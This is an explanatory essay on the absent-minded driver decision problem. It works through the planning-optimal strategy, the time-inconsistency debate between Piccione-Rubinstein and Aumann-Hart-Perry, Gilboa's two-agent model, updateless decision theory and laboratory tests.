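# The absent-minded driver as a test of act-based and policy-based decision theories

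## What is the driver's problem, and what is the difference between choosing an act and choosing a policy?

The absent-minded driver is a decision problem with one person, two identical intersections and no opponent. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) posed it in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* to show that the usual model of step-by-step decisions becomes ambiguous when the decision-maker can forget. It has since become a test case in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. The driver can work out his best plan with school algebra before setting out, but some respectable ways of reasoning at an intersection lead him to drop that plan. In 2009 Wei Dai brought the problem into the debate about updateless decision theory, which Dai had just proposed. In this theory, an agent chooses without first revising its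 beliefs based on what it observes.

### The drive

A man sits in a bar and plans his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, and the second leads home. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and must spend the night in a motel at the end of the road. The two intersections look the same to him, and when he reaches one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows the layout of the road and knows that he will be unable to tell the intersections apart.

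The decision tree runs from START to the first intersection, X. There, EXIT ends the drive with a payoff of 0, and CONTINUE leads to the second intersection, Y. At Y, EXIT ends the drive with a payoff of 4, and CONTINUE ends it with a payoff of 1. Chance plays no part unless the driver randomizes his choices.

The payoffs are utilities, so their spacing matters as well as their order. If the disastrous area is worth 0 and home is worth 4, a motel worth 1 means that the driver is indifferent between the motel for certain and a lottery with a one-in-four chance of home and a three-in-four chance of the disastrous area. This is why he can compare plans by their expected payoffs.

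Piccione and Rubinstein also rule out memory aids, which would remove the problem. If the driver turned over a card on the dashboard at the first intersection, he could recognize the second and get home every time.

### What the driver cannot tell apart

Game theorists describe what an agent knows by sorting the decision points of a game tree into information sets, which are groups of points that the agent cannot tell apart. The driver has only one information set, and it contains both intersections, X and Y. When he reaches an intersection, he can form a belief about which one it is, but he cannot check that belief.

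An agent can lack information because it never had it, like a poker player who has not seen the other hands, or because it had the information and lost it (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026, *What You Earn from What You Learn*). The second case is called imperfect recall. Formally, an agent has perfect recall if, for any two points in the same information set, it has passed through the same sequence of information sets and chosen the same acts on the way to each. The driver's recall is imperfect because X and Y are in the same information set, but he reaches X with no earlier intersections or acts, and Y after passing one intersection and choosing CONTINUE.

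Absentmindedness is a narrower condition than imperfect recall. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an information set as exhibiting absentmindedness when one point in the set lies on the path to another. Plenty of forgetting does not meet this definition. Someone who cannot remember whether she locked the front door, and has one chance to go back and check, has imperfect recall, but she faces the decision only once. The driver can face the same decision twice in one trip, and the second time he does not know that he has already made it.

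The driver's problem can arise even without a bad memory in the ordinary sense. Piccione and Rubinstein also imagine a driver who has a perfect mental picture of every intersection but still cannot work out that this one is the seventeenth. They take another interpretation from a 1957 paper by Isbell, in which the "driver" is an organisation whose many agents share the same interests and follow simple common instructions. Tewolde and colleagues use the wider model of imperfect recall for teams whose members cannot communicate and for AI systems that must delete private data. The driver's practical difficulty is that he must follow one instruction at two places where he would like to do different things.

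### The best plan

The plan "continue at X and exit at Y" would be worth 4, but the driver cannot carry it out because he cannot tell the intersections apart. A pure strategy, meaning a plan without randomness, assigns one act to each information set. The driver therefore has two pure strategies. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1, so with only these options he should plan to continue to the motel.

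He can do better by making himself unpredictable. A behavioural strategy is a rule that randomises afresh each time the agent reaches an information set. Suppose the driver tosses a fair coin at every intersection. Half of his trips then end at the first exit, a quarter end at home and a quarter at the motel, for an expected payoff of 1.25. That already beats the motel, and nothing obliges him to use a fair coin. Let p be the probability that he continues at an intersection:

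| Course of the drive | Probability | Payoff | Probability when p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit at X | 1 - p | 0 | 1/3 |
| Continue at X, exit at Y | p(1 - p) | 4 | 2/9 |
| Continue at both | p^2 | 1 | 4/9 |

Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding gives the plan's ex ante value, the payoff he can expect from it as judged before the drive:

p^2 + 4p(1 - p) = 4p - 3p^2

The slope of this curve, 4 - 6p, is positive below p = 2/3 and negative above it, so the value is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 8/3 - 4/3 = 4/3. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) call the plan with the highest ex ante value "planning-optimal". For this road, that plan is to continue with probability 2/3.

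The same expression can be written as 4/3 - 3(p - 2/3)^2, which shows how much the expected payoff falls when p differs from 2/3. Small errors in p make little difference. At p = 1/3 the expected payoff is exactly 1, the same as for always continuing, and every p strictly between 1/3 and 1 does better than that. Even the best plan gets the driver home on only two trips in nine and leaves him at the motel on four. A driver who could tell X from Y would get home every night and receive 4, three times the best plan's expected payoff.

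The driver has to toss the coin again at each intersection. Suppose instead that he tosses it once, in the bar, and follows the result for the whole trip, always continuing with probability q and otherwise always exiting. His expected payoff is q times 1 plus (1 - q) times 0, which is q, and so at most 1. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Piccione and Rubinstein explain that a mixed strategy never helps a lone decision maker, because its value is an average of the values of pure strategies, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. To get home, the driver must continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, though the two look alike. Separate tosses sometimes produce that sequence, but a single toss in the bar never does, because it makes him act the same way at both intersections.

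Randomizing helps the driver only because he is absent-minded. When no path enters an information set more than once, the expected payoff is linear in the probability of any act there, with the rest of the strategy fixed. A linear function is highest at one of its endpoints, so some pure strategy does at least as well as any behavioural one. Piccione and Rubinstein credit this result to Isbell. The driver's route home enters his one information set twice, so his expected payoff contains the product p(1 - p) and peaks at a value of p between 0 and 1.

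It is a further assumption that the driver has a coin weighted two to one. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their first critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) insist that this is far from obvious, and they think the puzzle is sharpest without the coin.

### What the driver chooses at an intersection

If the driver can use a coin to randomize, there is little dispute about what he should plan in the bar. But when he reaches an intersection and reconsiders, one way of reasoning seems to overturn that plan. What he should conclude there depends on three choices about how to set up his reasoning, which writers on the problem often make all at once.

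An act-based theory ranks the acts open to the agent in its present situation, so an act-based driver compares exiting here with continuing here. A policy-based theory ranks whole rules from observations to acts, and the agent then follows the best rule. The driver only ever makes one observation, "I am at an intersection", so his policy is a single number, the probability p of continuing at every intersection he meets. This makes the distinction easy to miss, because an act and a policy can contain the same number. "Continue here with probability 2/3" is a randomised act because it applies only to the present intersection, while "continue at every intersection with probability 2/3" is a policy.

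A driver can choose a policy without having committed to it in the bar. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* (2026), a forum essay that maps the rival theories, warns that describing an agent's options as plans does not imply any earlier commitment. A policy-based driver who forgot to plan can work out the best p for the first time at Y and act on it there.

He also has to decide what his choice controls. Under causal control, his present choice determines only the present act and its effects. Under logical control, it determines the output of his decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) illustrate logical control with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and add 6288 to 1048, both display 7336, although neither display causes the other. On this view, the driver's reasoning at X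 is the same calculation as his reasoning at Y.

A driver who has so far planned always to continue now considers exiting. If he thinks in terms of causal control, he notes that he may already be at Y, in which case he has passed X whatever he decides now, and exiting takes him home. If he thinks in terms of logical control, he notes that the same reasoning would have led him to exit at X, so a driver who reasons this way never reaches Y and gets 0. If he randomises, logical control fixes the same probability p at both intersections, but the two coin tosses are still independent.

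*Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, notes that the driver's two choices are linked only by his poor memory. This is unusual among problems of this kind, many of which involve an outsider who has predicted what the agent will do.

One can assume that the driver's choice applies at both intersections without appealing to logic. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) compares two agents who consider changing their strategy. One expects the change to apply only at the present point, while the other expects it to apply at every point in the same information set. The paper pairs the second assumption with evidential decision theory, on which the driver's act at one intersection can be good evidence about his act at the other.

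The remaining choice is whether to update on "I am at an intersection". A driver who updates gives some probability, alpha, to being at X and the rest to being at Y, and weighs his options accordingly. Alpha is a self-locating probability, which means it concerns where the driver is on the road, and he may not know this even if he knows exactly how the whole trip will go. For instance, if he is certain to continue at every intersection, he knows that he will pass X and then Y and end at the motel, but he still cannot tell which intersection he is at now. A driver who does not update keeps judging plans from START with the formula 4p - 3p^2, which does not include alpha. The evidence is peculiar because he already knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection, so seeing one rules out no course that the drive might take.

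The answer to one of these questions doesn't necessarily determine the answers to the others. A driver might assume he has logical control and still use alpha in his calculations, or he might rank single acts but evaluate them all from START. The named decision theories are largely different combinations of answers to these questions.

An agent who follows causal decision theory picks the act whose effects it expects to be best. An agent who follows evidential decision theory picks the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. Under timeless decision theory, as summarized in Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), the agent chooses as if it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out, everywhere that computation occurs. Yudkowsky and Soares later proposed functional decision theory, under which the agent asks which output of its decision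 procedure would lead to the best outcome. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* page defines an updateless agent as one that finds the policy it would rate highest given its prior beliefs, those it held before observing anything, and does what that policy prescribes for its situation.

Updateless theory grew out of *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Dai's algorithm looks for the places where the world calls it with a given input, then picks the output with the best overall consequences, without explicitly updating on that input. This first version chose one output for the input at hand. According to LessWrong, Dai then noticed that it could fail to coordinate with itself, and a later version ranked whole policies instead. Dai discussed the absent-minded driver on the same forum in September 2009. The problem suited that discussion because an updateless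 agent can arrive at p = 2/3 without asking which intersection it has reached.

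## Why does thinking again at an intersection seem to overturn the plan?

Unlike an updateless agent, the driver in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper asks which intersection he has reached. The paper starts with a driver who has no coin to flip, so he plans to continue at every intersection, which is worth 1. He reconsiders this plan when he comes to an intersection.

### The driver without a coin

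A driver who always continues passes X once and Y once on every trip, so at an intersection he gives each a probability of 1/2. Exiting now gets him 0 if he is at X and 4 if he is at Y, for an expected payoff of 2. Continuing takes him to the motel in either case, for a payoff of 1, so it seems he should exit.

That conclusion does not last either, because each choice changes his belief about where he is in a way that makes the other choice look better. If he exits whenever he thinks the matter through, he would have exited at X, so he must be there now. Exiting at X leads to the disastrous area, so continuing is better. But if he continues for that reason, he would also have continued at X, which puts alpha back at 1/2 and makes exiting look worth 2 again.

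Economists say an agent is time inconsistent when it makes a plan and later prefers to drop it. Usually this happens because the agent's tastes have changed or it has learned how some chance event turned out. Piccione and Rubinstein stress that neither is true of the driver. He still wants what he wanted in the bar, where he already knew he would reach an intersection. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, notes that the driver's only new information is that it is time to act.

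Piccione and Rubinstein trace the paradox to a conflict between two principles. The first is that an agent who has chosen an optimal plan need not check it again while carrying it out unless its information or tastes have changed, so the driver should continue. The second is that an agent should always maximise its expected payoff given its present beliefs, so the driver should exit. The two principles never conflict for agents with perfect recall, because a plan is optimal at the outset exactly when it remains optimal at every point the agent reaches. Theorists working on such agents therefore didn't need to decide which principle takes priority.

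Some critics considered the version without a coin a side issue. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that rationality means choosing well from a given set of alternatives, which need not include a lottery. Giving the driver a coin lets him escape the circular reasoning, but he would still want to change his plan at an intersection.

### The driver with a coin

To review the best plan, p = 2/3, at an intersection, the driver needs a value for alpha, and Piccione and Rubinstein take it from long-run frequencies. They ask what share of his visits to an intersection would be visits to X if he made the trip again and again under the same plan. On 900 trips with p = 2/3 he would reach X 900 times and Y 600 times, so alpha is 900/1500, or 0.6. In general, every trip passes X and a fraction p of trips also reach Y, which gives

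alpha = 1/(1 + p)

Alpha is 1/2 for a driver who always continues and 1 for a driver who always exits. The driver without a coin went back and forth between these two beliefs.

The general rule divides the probability of reaching a given decision point by the sum of these probabilities over the information set. Tewolde and colleagues use the same rule under the name "generalized thirding". Piccione and Rubinstein warn that it resembles Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, only in notation. The denominator in Bayes' rule is a probability and cannot exceed 1, whereas here it is 1 + p, the expected number of intersections on a trip.

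The driver can still get the same answer by ordinary conditioning if he treats the time as uncertain. Suppose he reaches X in the first hour and, if he continues, Y in the second. Before looking at the road, he thinks either hour is equally likely. He then has probability 1/2 of being at X, p/2 of being at Y, and (1 - p)/2 of having already left the highway. Seeing an intersection rules out the last possibility, so his probability of being at X becomes 1/(1 + p). Piccione and Rubinstein give this justification using a different example. They do not insist on frequency-based beliefs, since they also find halving reasonable and think the paradox remains under either rule.

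Now the driver reconsiders p. If he is at X, the whole drive lies ahead of him, and continuing with probability p is worth 4p - 3p^2, as it was in the bar. If he is at Y, exiting pays 4 and continuing pays 1, so the same p is worth 4(1 - p) + p, or 4 - 3p. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

alpha(4p - 3p^2) + (1 - alpha)(4 - 3p)

With alpha held fixed, the slope of this expression in p is 7 alpha - 3 - 6 alpha p. Setting the slope to zero gives the best value on review:

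p = (7 alpha - 3)/(6 alpha)

At alpha = 0.6, the formula gives a best p of 1/3, so the driver, who planned to continue with probability 2/3, now wants to continue with probability 1/3. The change raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8 when calculated at the intersection, but lowers the value of his plan from 4/3 to 1 when calculated at the bar. If alpha were below 3/7, the formula would give a negative number and the best p would be 0, but frequency beliefs never put alpha below 1/2.

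A small reduction in p from 2/3 barely lowers his expected payoff if he is at X, because 4p - 3p^2 peaks at p = 2/3. If he is at Y, the same reduction clearly raises his expected payoff, because exiting yields 3 more than continuing. Any probability of being at Y, however small, is therefore a reason to exit more often than he planned. He keeps to the plan only if alpha = 1, meaning he is certain he has not yet passed X. Piccione and Rubinstein find this belief unreasonable in someone who continues two times out of three.

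Halpern, another respondent, does arrive at alpha = 1, by assuming that a driver who reviews his plan believes he is at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein see one possible rationale for this assumption. If the driver wants to change the plan, he might infer that he has not had the chance before, since he would have changed it then. But a driver who reviews the plan and decides to keep it cannot infer this, and he may well be at Y.

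### The plan that survives review

Moving to p = 1/3 does not end the matter. A driver who follows that plan reaches Y less often, so his alpha rises to 3/4, and on review he wants p = 1/2. Putting alpha = 1/(1 + p) into the formula for the best p reduces it to 2/3 - p/2, which gives the following results:

| Planned p | alpha | Best p on review | Ex ante value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
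| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 4/9 | 32/27 (about 1.19) |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/12 | 5/4 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1 |

Only p = 4/9 stays the same when the driver reconsiders it. (Piccione and Rubinstein state it as exiting with probability 5/9.) If he kept adopting the revised p as his new plan, each value would fall on the opposite side of 4/9 from the last and half as far away. The driver without a coin has no such value to approach, so his reasoning never settles.

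The driver's expected payoff is about 11 percent lower under the self-consistent plan than under the best one. He gets home slightly more often, on 20 trips in 81 instead of 18, but he ends up in the disastrous area on 45 trips in 81 instead of 27.

The conflict can arise even when the best plan doesn't involve randomising. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an agent who chooses left or right at up to two points that it cannot tell apart, then makes a final choice at a point it can recognise. Going left all three times gives a payoff of 1. Going left, then right, then right again gives 3, and every other course gives 0. The best plan is to always go left, even if the agent may randomise. But when the agent reaches one of the two points it cannot tell apart, it assigns a probability of 1/2 to being at each, so going right from then on seems to have an expected payoff of 1.5.

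### What the review assumes about later acts

Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time consistent if, at every information set the agent reaches while following it, no other strategy for the rest of the problem has a higher expected payoff, calculated with beliefs that fit the strategy being tested. The driver's best plan, p = 2/3, is not time consistent, and only p = 4/9 is.

Optimal plans can also fail this test when an agent forgets without being absent-minded. In another of their examples, an agent sees the result of a chance event and can either stop for a payoff of 2 or go on to a later choice, when it will have forgotten the result. The best advance plan is to stop after one result and go on after the other. Yet once the agent sees the result after which it planned to stop, it would rather go on and change its later choice too, though here the change of mind at least follows from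 something the agent has learned.

Under this definition, when the driver considers p = 1/3, he supposes that he will use it here and, if he is now at X and continues, also at Y. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that this presumes an ability to commit to future acts, and that it would be naive for an agent to count on this ability if it knows it may revise the plan again. The absent-minded driver is in that position, because at Y he will be in the same state of mind as now and will have the same reasons to reconsider.

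He also treats his past and his future differently. His alpha of 0.6 comes from the old plan, so he assumes that if he has already passed X, he continued there with probability 2/3, but that he will continue with probability 1/3 from now on. A commenter on Dai's 2009 post about the driver objected that he cannot assume alpha and then choose p, because alpha depends on p. The definition of time consistency only partly resolves this objection. It requires alpha to fit the plan under review, which gives 4/9, but the driver still judges every alternative with the alpha of the plan he would be leaving. That is reasonable if he is changing his mind for the first time, but hard to reconcile with the idea that he would have reasoned the same way at X.

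Memory raises a further difficulty. Rubinstein (1998), in the textbook chapter *Modeling Limited Memory*, points out that talk of changing a strategy assumes that the agent remembers the change, while the formal model leaves open whether the agent can. If the driver remembered at Y that he had changed his plan at an intersection, he would know that he had passed X and would no longer be lost.

Frequency beliefs do not overturn the plan by themselves. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove that the best plan survives review if the driver treats only his present act as open to change. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from this result, that frequency beliefs combined with causal decision theory are compatible with the policy that is best ex ante. The move from 2/3 to 1/3 therefore also requires assuming that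 a decision made at X settles what the driver does at Y. Rubinstein does not think that theorists can simply drop this assumption, because people can often determine now what they will do later, and he knows of no principle of rationality that requires an agent to regard its future acts as beyond its control.

### Whether the driver learns anything

The argument for keeping the plan rests on the claim that the driver has received no new information. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) shows that his probabilities can change even so. In its example, an absent-minded passenger rides in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each intersection, whatever he wants. At START, his probability of reaching the end of the road is 1/4. At an intersection, he assigns probability 2/3 to being at X and 1/3 to being at Y, so his probability of reaching the end rises to 2/3 × 1/4 +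 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, even though he was certain all along that he would come to an intersection.

Suppose someone offers the passenger a 30-dollar ticket that pays 100 dollars if the car reaches the end. At START he expects to lose 5 dollars on it and should refuse. At an intersection he expects to gain 3.33 dollars and should buy. He can approve of both decisions in advance, even though they look like the driver's change of mind. If he buys at every intersection, he holds one ticket on trips that end at X and two on trips that go further, including every winning trip. At START, he can expect this policy to earn him an average of 5 dollars a trip.

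Aumann and colleagues treat the passenger's case as separate from the driver's because it compares a bet at START with a bet at an intersection, not a plan with its execution. The case still bears on the principle of keeping plans, since an agent's probabilities can change even without new information about the route, and this change alone gives no reason to abandon a plan. The driver's own valuation shifts in the same way. If he keeps to p = 2/3, he values the drive at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 when he reaches an intersection. Grove and Halpern observe in another reply that at the intersection he would refuse an offer of 4/3 to give up the drive, though in the bar he would have called it fair.

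*Remarks on the absentminded driver* describes the driver as reconsidering because he learns that circumstances have changed, as he had expected all along. It concludes that he only appears to be in danger of going back on his strategy. On this description, he learns at the intersection that he is no longer in the bar, but he allowed for that when he made the plan, so it cannot show that he planned badly.

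### States that depend on the act

In their original paper, Piccione and Rubinstein called commitment to the best ex ante strategy "obviously the normative rule of behavior". But they said they had no firm view on how to resolve the conflict between the two ways of reasoning, and they were still confused about it after reading the replies. They also noted that Binmore and Lipman had argued that a strategy other than the ex ante best is reasonable.

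One possible resolution is that the driver should not maximise expected payoff in the usual way, because his problem does not have the form that the usual theory requires. In the statistician Savage's framework, an agent lists the possible states of the world, assigns them probabilities, and works out what each act would lead to in each state. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, explains that Savage requires the states to be causally independent of the act, so that the agent can use the same probabilities for every act it compares. Someone deciding whether to walk or take a bus can treat heavy and light traffic as states, since their choice does not affect the traffic.

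The driver's states are "I am at X" and "I am at Y". Piccione and Rubinstein object that whether he is at Y depends on what he did at X, and therefore on what he does now, since one strategy covers both intersections. The driver without a coin calculated that exiting was worth 2 by using alpha = 1/2, which is right for a driver who always continues. For a driver who always exits, alpha is 1 and exiting is worth 0. If the driver without a coin uses the alpha that is right for each strategy, he finds that continuing is worth 1 and exiting is worth 0, as he did in the bar.

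Whether this objection applies depends on what the driver is choosing. If he is choosing one rule for both intersections, his choice affects whether he ever reaches Y, so Savage's condition fails. If he is choosing only his present act, the condition as Bradley states it holds, because a driver already at Y cannot undo having passed X by exiting now. An act-based theorist can therefore still maximise expected payoff if the driver treats his behaviour at the other intersection as given. Aumann and colleagues take this position in their reply. They agree that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that this is a paradox or an inconsistency.

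## How do Aumann, Hart and Perry make the plan and the act agree?

When the driver reconsiders and moves from p = 2/3 to p = 1/3, he changes what he does both at the intersection in front of him and at Y, if he has yet to reach it. Aumann, Hart and Perry object to the second change. They argue that if he reconsiders only what he does here and now, he has no reason to leave his plan. In an early version of their paper, they called Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis "unsound", but by December 1996 they had softened this to "questionable".

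The calculation behind this argument also appears in the paper Aumann, Hart and Perry were criticising. Piccione and Rubinstein call it the "modified multiself approach" and thank Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson for discussions that helped shape it. They offer it as one of several readings of the problem, whereas Aumann, Hart and Perry think it is the only correct one.

### Three premises

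The argument has three premises, which Piccione and Rubinstein quote in their reply. The first is that a driver at one intersection can "determine the action only there", not at the other. The second is that "whatever reasoning obtains at one must obtain also at the other". The third is that the driver is aware that the same reasoning applies at both.

The first premise is causal control, so the driver takes his behaviour at the other intersection as given. The other two imply that he expects to use there whatever value of p he settles on here. So a value of p is acceptable only if a driver who expects to use it at the other intersection cannot gain by using a different one at this intersection. Aumann, Hart and Perry call such a plan action-optimal.

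Game theorists test for equilibrium between separate players in the same way. They hold everyone else's behaviour fixed, check whether any player could gain by changing, and keep only the combinations in which nobody could. Here the players are the same driver at two different times. Economists had long divided people into "selves" to study how their tastes change over time, a method Piccione and Rubinstein trace to a 1956 paper by Strotz. The usual version has one self for each information set. The driver has only one information set, so a single self would control both intersections and would keep only the plan p = 4/9. The modified version has a separate self for each visit to an intersection.

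### What one act is worth

Suppose the driver continues with probability p at the other intersection, and let q be the probability that he continues at this one.

If he is at X, exiting gives him a payoff of 0. Continuing takes him to Y, where continuing with probability p gives him an expected payoff of 4 - 3p, as in the original review. Continuing with probability q at X therefore gives him an expected payoff of q(4 - 3p).

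If he is at Y, what he did at X no longer affects the payoff, and q is worth 4 - 3q.

Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the value of the present act:

alpha q(4 - 3p) + (1 - alpha)(4 - 3q)

Alpha depends on p and not on q, because his chance of having got past X depends on how he behaves there. With frequency beliefs, alpha = 1/(1 + p) and 1 - alpha = p/(1 + p). The slope of the expression in q is then

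[(4 - 3p) - 3p]/(1 + p) = (4 - 6p)/(1 + p)

The value of the act is linear in q. The driver should continue for certain if the slope is positive and exit for certain if it is negative. He therefore has a reason to depart from a randomised plan unless the slope is zero, which happens only at p = 2/3.

| p at the other intersection | alpha | Exit here | Continue here | Better act here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
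| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Continue |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1 | 2.5 | Continue |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 1.23 | 2.15 | Continue |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Neither |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | Exit |

The row for p = 2/3 is easy to check by hand, as Piccione and Rubinstein do. Exiting yields 4 if he is at Y, which has probability 2/5, so its expected payoff is 8/5. If he continues from X, he will exit at Y with probability 1/3, so his expected payoff is 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues from Y, he gets 1. The expected payoff of continuing is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5.

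The plan p = 4/9 fails this test, although it is the only one that survives Piccione and Rubinstein's review. A driver who expects to continue with probability 4/9 at the other intersection would do much better by continuing for certain at this one.

At p = 2/3 the driver is indifferent among all values of q, so the calculation gives him no reason to use 2/3 now. Exiting for certain, for example, would also be worth 8/5. But 2/3 is the only probability he can expect himself to use at both intersections without wanting to do something else at either. Such indifference is normal when players randomise in equilibrium, because a player who strictly preferred one act would just choose it.

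The first and last rows show that no pure strategy is action-optimal, which is why the driver without a coin kept changing his mind. Yet his best plan is to always continue. Aumann, Hart and Perry's method therefore makes the plan and the act agree only for a driver who can randomise. It does not resolve the version without a coin, which Piccione and Rubinstein find the most puzzling.

### Why the two analyses agree

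The plan's ex ante value, 4p - 3p^2, has slope 4 - 6p. The slope of the present act's value is the same quantity divided by 1 + p, the expected number of intersections on a trip. Since 1 + p is positive, the two slopes always have the same sign and are both zero at p = 2/3, so both analyses give that value.

The match is easier to see over the 900 trips at p = 2/3 used earlier to find alpha, which include 900 visits to X and 600 to Y. At X, continuing is worth 2 more than exiting, and at Y it is worth 3 less. Per unit of extra probability, a slight rise in the driver's probability of continuing therefore gains 2 × 900 = 1,800 at X and loses 3 × 600 = 1,800 at Y. The driver compares these totals in the bar, but at an intersection he compares the averages per visit, since his alpha is X's share of the visits. These averages are the totals divided by all 1,500 visits, so they balance too.

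If Aumann, Hart and Perry are right about control, the earlier review overstates the case for exiting because it counts the gain from exiting at Y twice and the loss from exiting at X only once. The driver counts the gain once for the possibility that he is at Y now, and again for the possibility that he is at X now and will reach Y later. In the same figures, the first possibility covers the 600 visits to Y, and the second covers the 900 visits to X, two-thirds of which lead to those same 600 visits to Y. Holding behaviour at the other intersection fixed removes the second count.

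The agreement also depends on frequency beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that it fails with halving, because alpha, the driver's probability of being at the first intersection, would then be 2/3 at the best plan. Continuing would be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3.

### The general result

Piccione and Rubinstein prove in their Proposition 3 that this agreement holds in any finite decision problem with a single agent, whatever the agent forgets. If a behavioural strategy has the highest ex ante value, then at every information set the agent reaches, no available act has a higher expected payoff than an act the strategy uses. The result requires the agent to have frequency beliefs and to assume that it will follow the strategy everywhere else, including on any later visit to the same information set.

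This holds in general for the same reason as in the 900 trips. Suppose an agent shifts a little probability from one act to another at an information set. To a first approximation, the effect on the plan's ex ante value is the sum of the effects at each decision point in the set, weighted by how often the agent gets there. That sum equals the expected number of visits multiplied by the difference in expected payoff between the two acts, calculated on the spot. If the agent could gain on the spot by switching acts, it could also have improved the plan by shifting a little probability in advance, so the plan was not optimal. The converse fails, because a plan that no small change would improve can still be far from optimal.

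The proof relies on small shifts in probability, so it does not cover the driver without a coin. It also requires every decision point to belong to exactly one information set. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, drops this condition and constructs a case in which the best plan is not action-optimal. This could happen, for example, to a person Piccione and Rubinstein mention, who would recognise the first intersection but could not tell at the second which one he was at. On the driver's road, his best plan is to continue when sure and exit when unsure, which is worth 4. But suppose that at Y he gives each intersection a probability of 1/2. Exiting then seems to be worth 2, while continuing seems to be worth 2.5, because he would get home if he were at X and end up at the motel if he were at Y. His mistake is failing to infer from his uncertainty that he cannot be at X.

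Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend the method to games with several players. In one of their examples, an absent-minded driver is fleeing a policeman, who waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond the second. The second exit has a camera, so the driver is certain to be caught there. She receives 1 if she escapes and 0 if she is caught, and the policeman loses 1 if she escapes.

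This game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies, meaning that for every pair of strategies, at least one player would gain by changing alone. If the driver chooses the same p for both exits, her best response to any strategy of the policeman is either always to exit or always to continue. The policeman then does best to wait where that choice takes her, which gives her a reason to switch.

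There is an equilibrium when the driver controls only her present act. She continues with probability of about 0.62, and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability of about 0.45. Each is then indifferent between the available acts, even though continuing with that probability gives her the lowest ex ante value of any plan against that policeman. Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind, and that the new definition coincides with the familiar ones when all players have perfect recall. They consider the new definition suitable only where players cannot control their future acts, and accept that other situations may call for giving players more control.

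### Two agents in place of one driver

Gilboa reaches the same answer by changing the problem. In his view, a correctly drawn decision tree never puts two points on one path into the same information set. He replaces the driver with two agents who have the same payoffs. Each has a probability of 1/2 of acting first, and an agent who has to act does not know whether the other has already acted.

Suppose one agent continues with probability q and the other with probability p. If the first agent is at X, the trip is worth q(4 - 3p). If the first agent comes second, the trip is worth p(4 - 3q), because the agents reach Y only if the other one continues. The average is

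2p + 2q - 3pq

The agent's expected payoff has slope 2 - 3p in q, which is zero at p = 2/3. This is the only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike, and it matches the driver's best plan. Gilboa's game also yields the driver's alpha by ordinary conditioning. An agent is at X with probability 1/2 and at Y with probability p/2, so an agent who has to act is at X with probability 1/(1 + p). Gilboa's model and Aumann, Hart and Perry's lead to the same calculation. Deck and Sarangi credit the economist Bart Lipman with showing that the two models are equivalent (*Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, 2006).

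One difference between the models is that two agents need not behave alike. Suppose one always exits and the other always continues. If the exiting agent comes first, the trip ends in the disastrous area. If the continuing agent comes first, the exiting agent gets the pair home. The average payoff is 2, and neither agent can gain by changing alone. A single driver cannot achieve this, because he would have to know at each intersection which agent he was. Aumann, Hart and Perry's second premise excludes such arrangements by requiring the same reasoning at both intersections. Gilboa has to exclude them by considering only symmetric equilibria.

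Piccione and Rubinstein object that Gilboa's game fits neither the physical situation nor the way anyone would perceive it. They find it hard to believe that a driver would see himself as two selves, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's choice as given. They also complain that the language of agents settles the dispute by definition, because it cannot describe a driver who controls what he does later.

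### Tests in the laboratory

Experimenters can run Gilboa's version without making anyone forget. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argue that the standard methods of experimental economics cannot induce absentmindedness, so they used pairs of people. Both members of a pair received the same payoff. Chance decided who controlled which exit, and each person chose without knowing their own role. When Huck and Müller kept re-pairing people at random, they found strong support for the equilibrium that matches the driver's best plan. Deck and Sarangi report that when the same two people stayed together, one settled on exiting and the other on staying.

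The difference between the two treatments fits the theory well. Partners who meet repeatedly have time to learn who exits and who stays, which a lone driver cannot do. But the experiment shows how separate people adapt to one another, and they may adapt this way even if a single driver would reason differently. Deck and Sarangi add that people may be less willing to exit when they know they are risking a partner's money.

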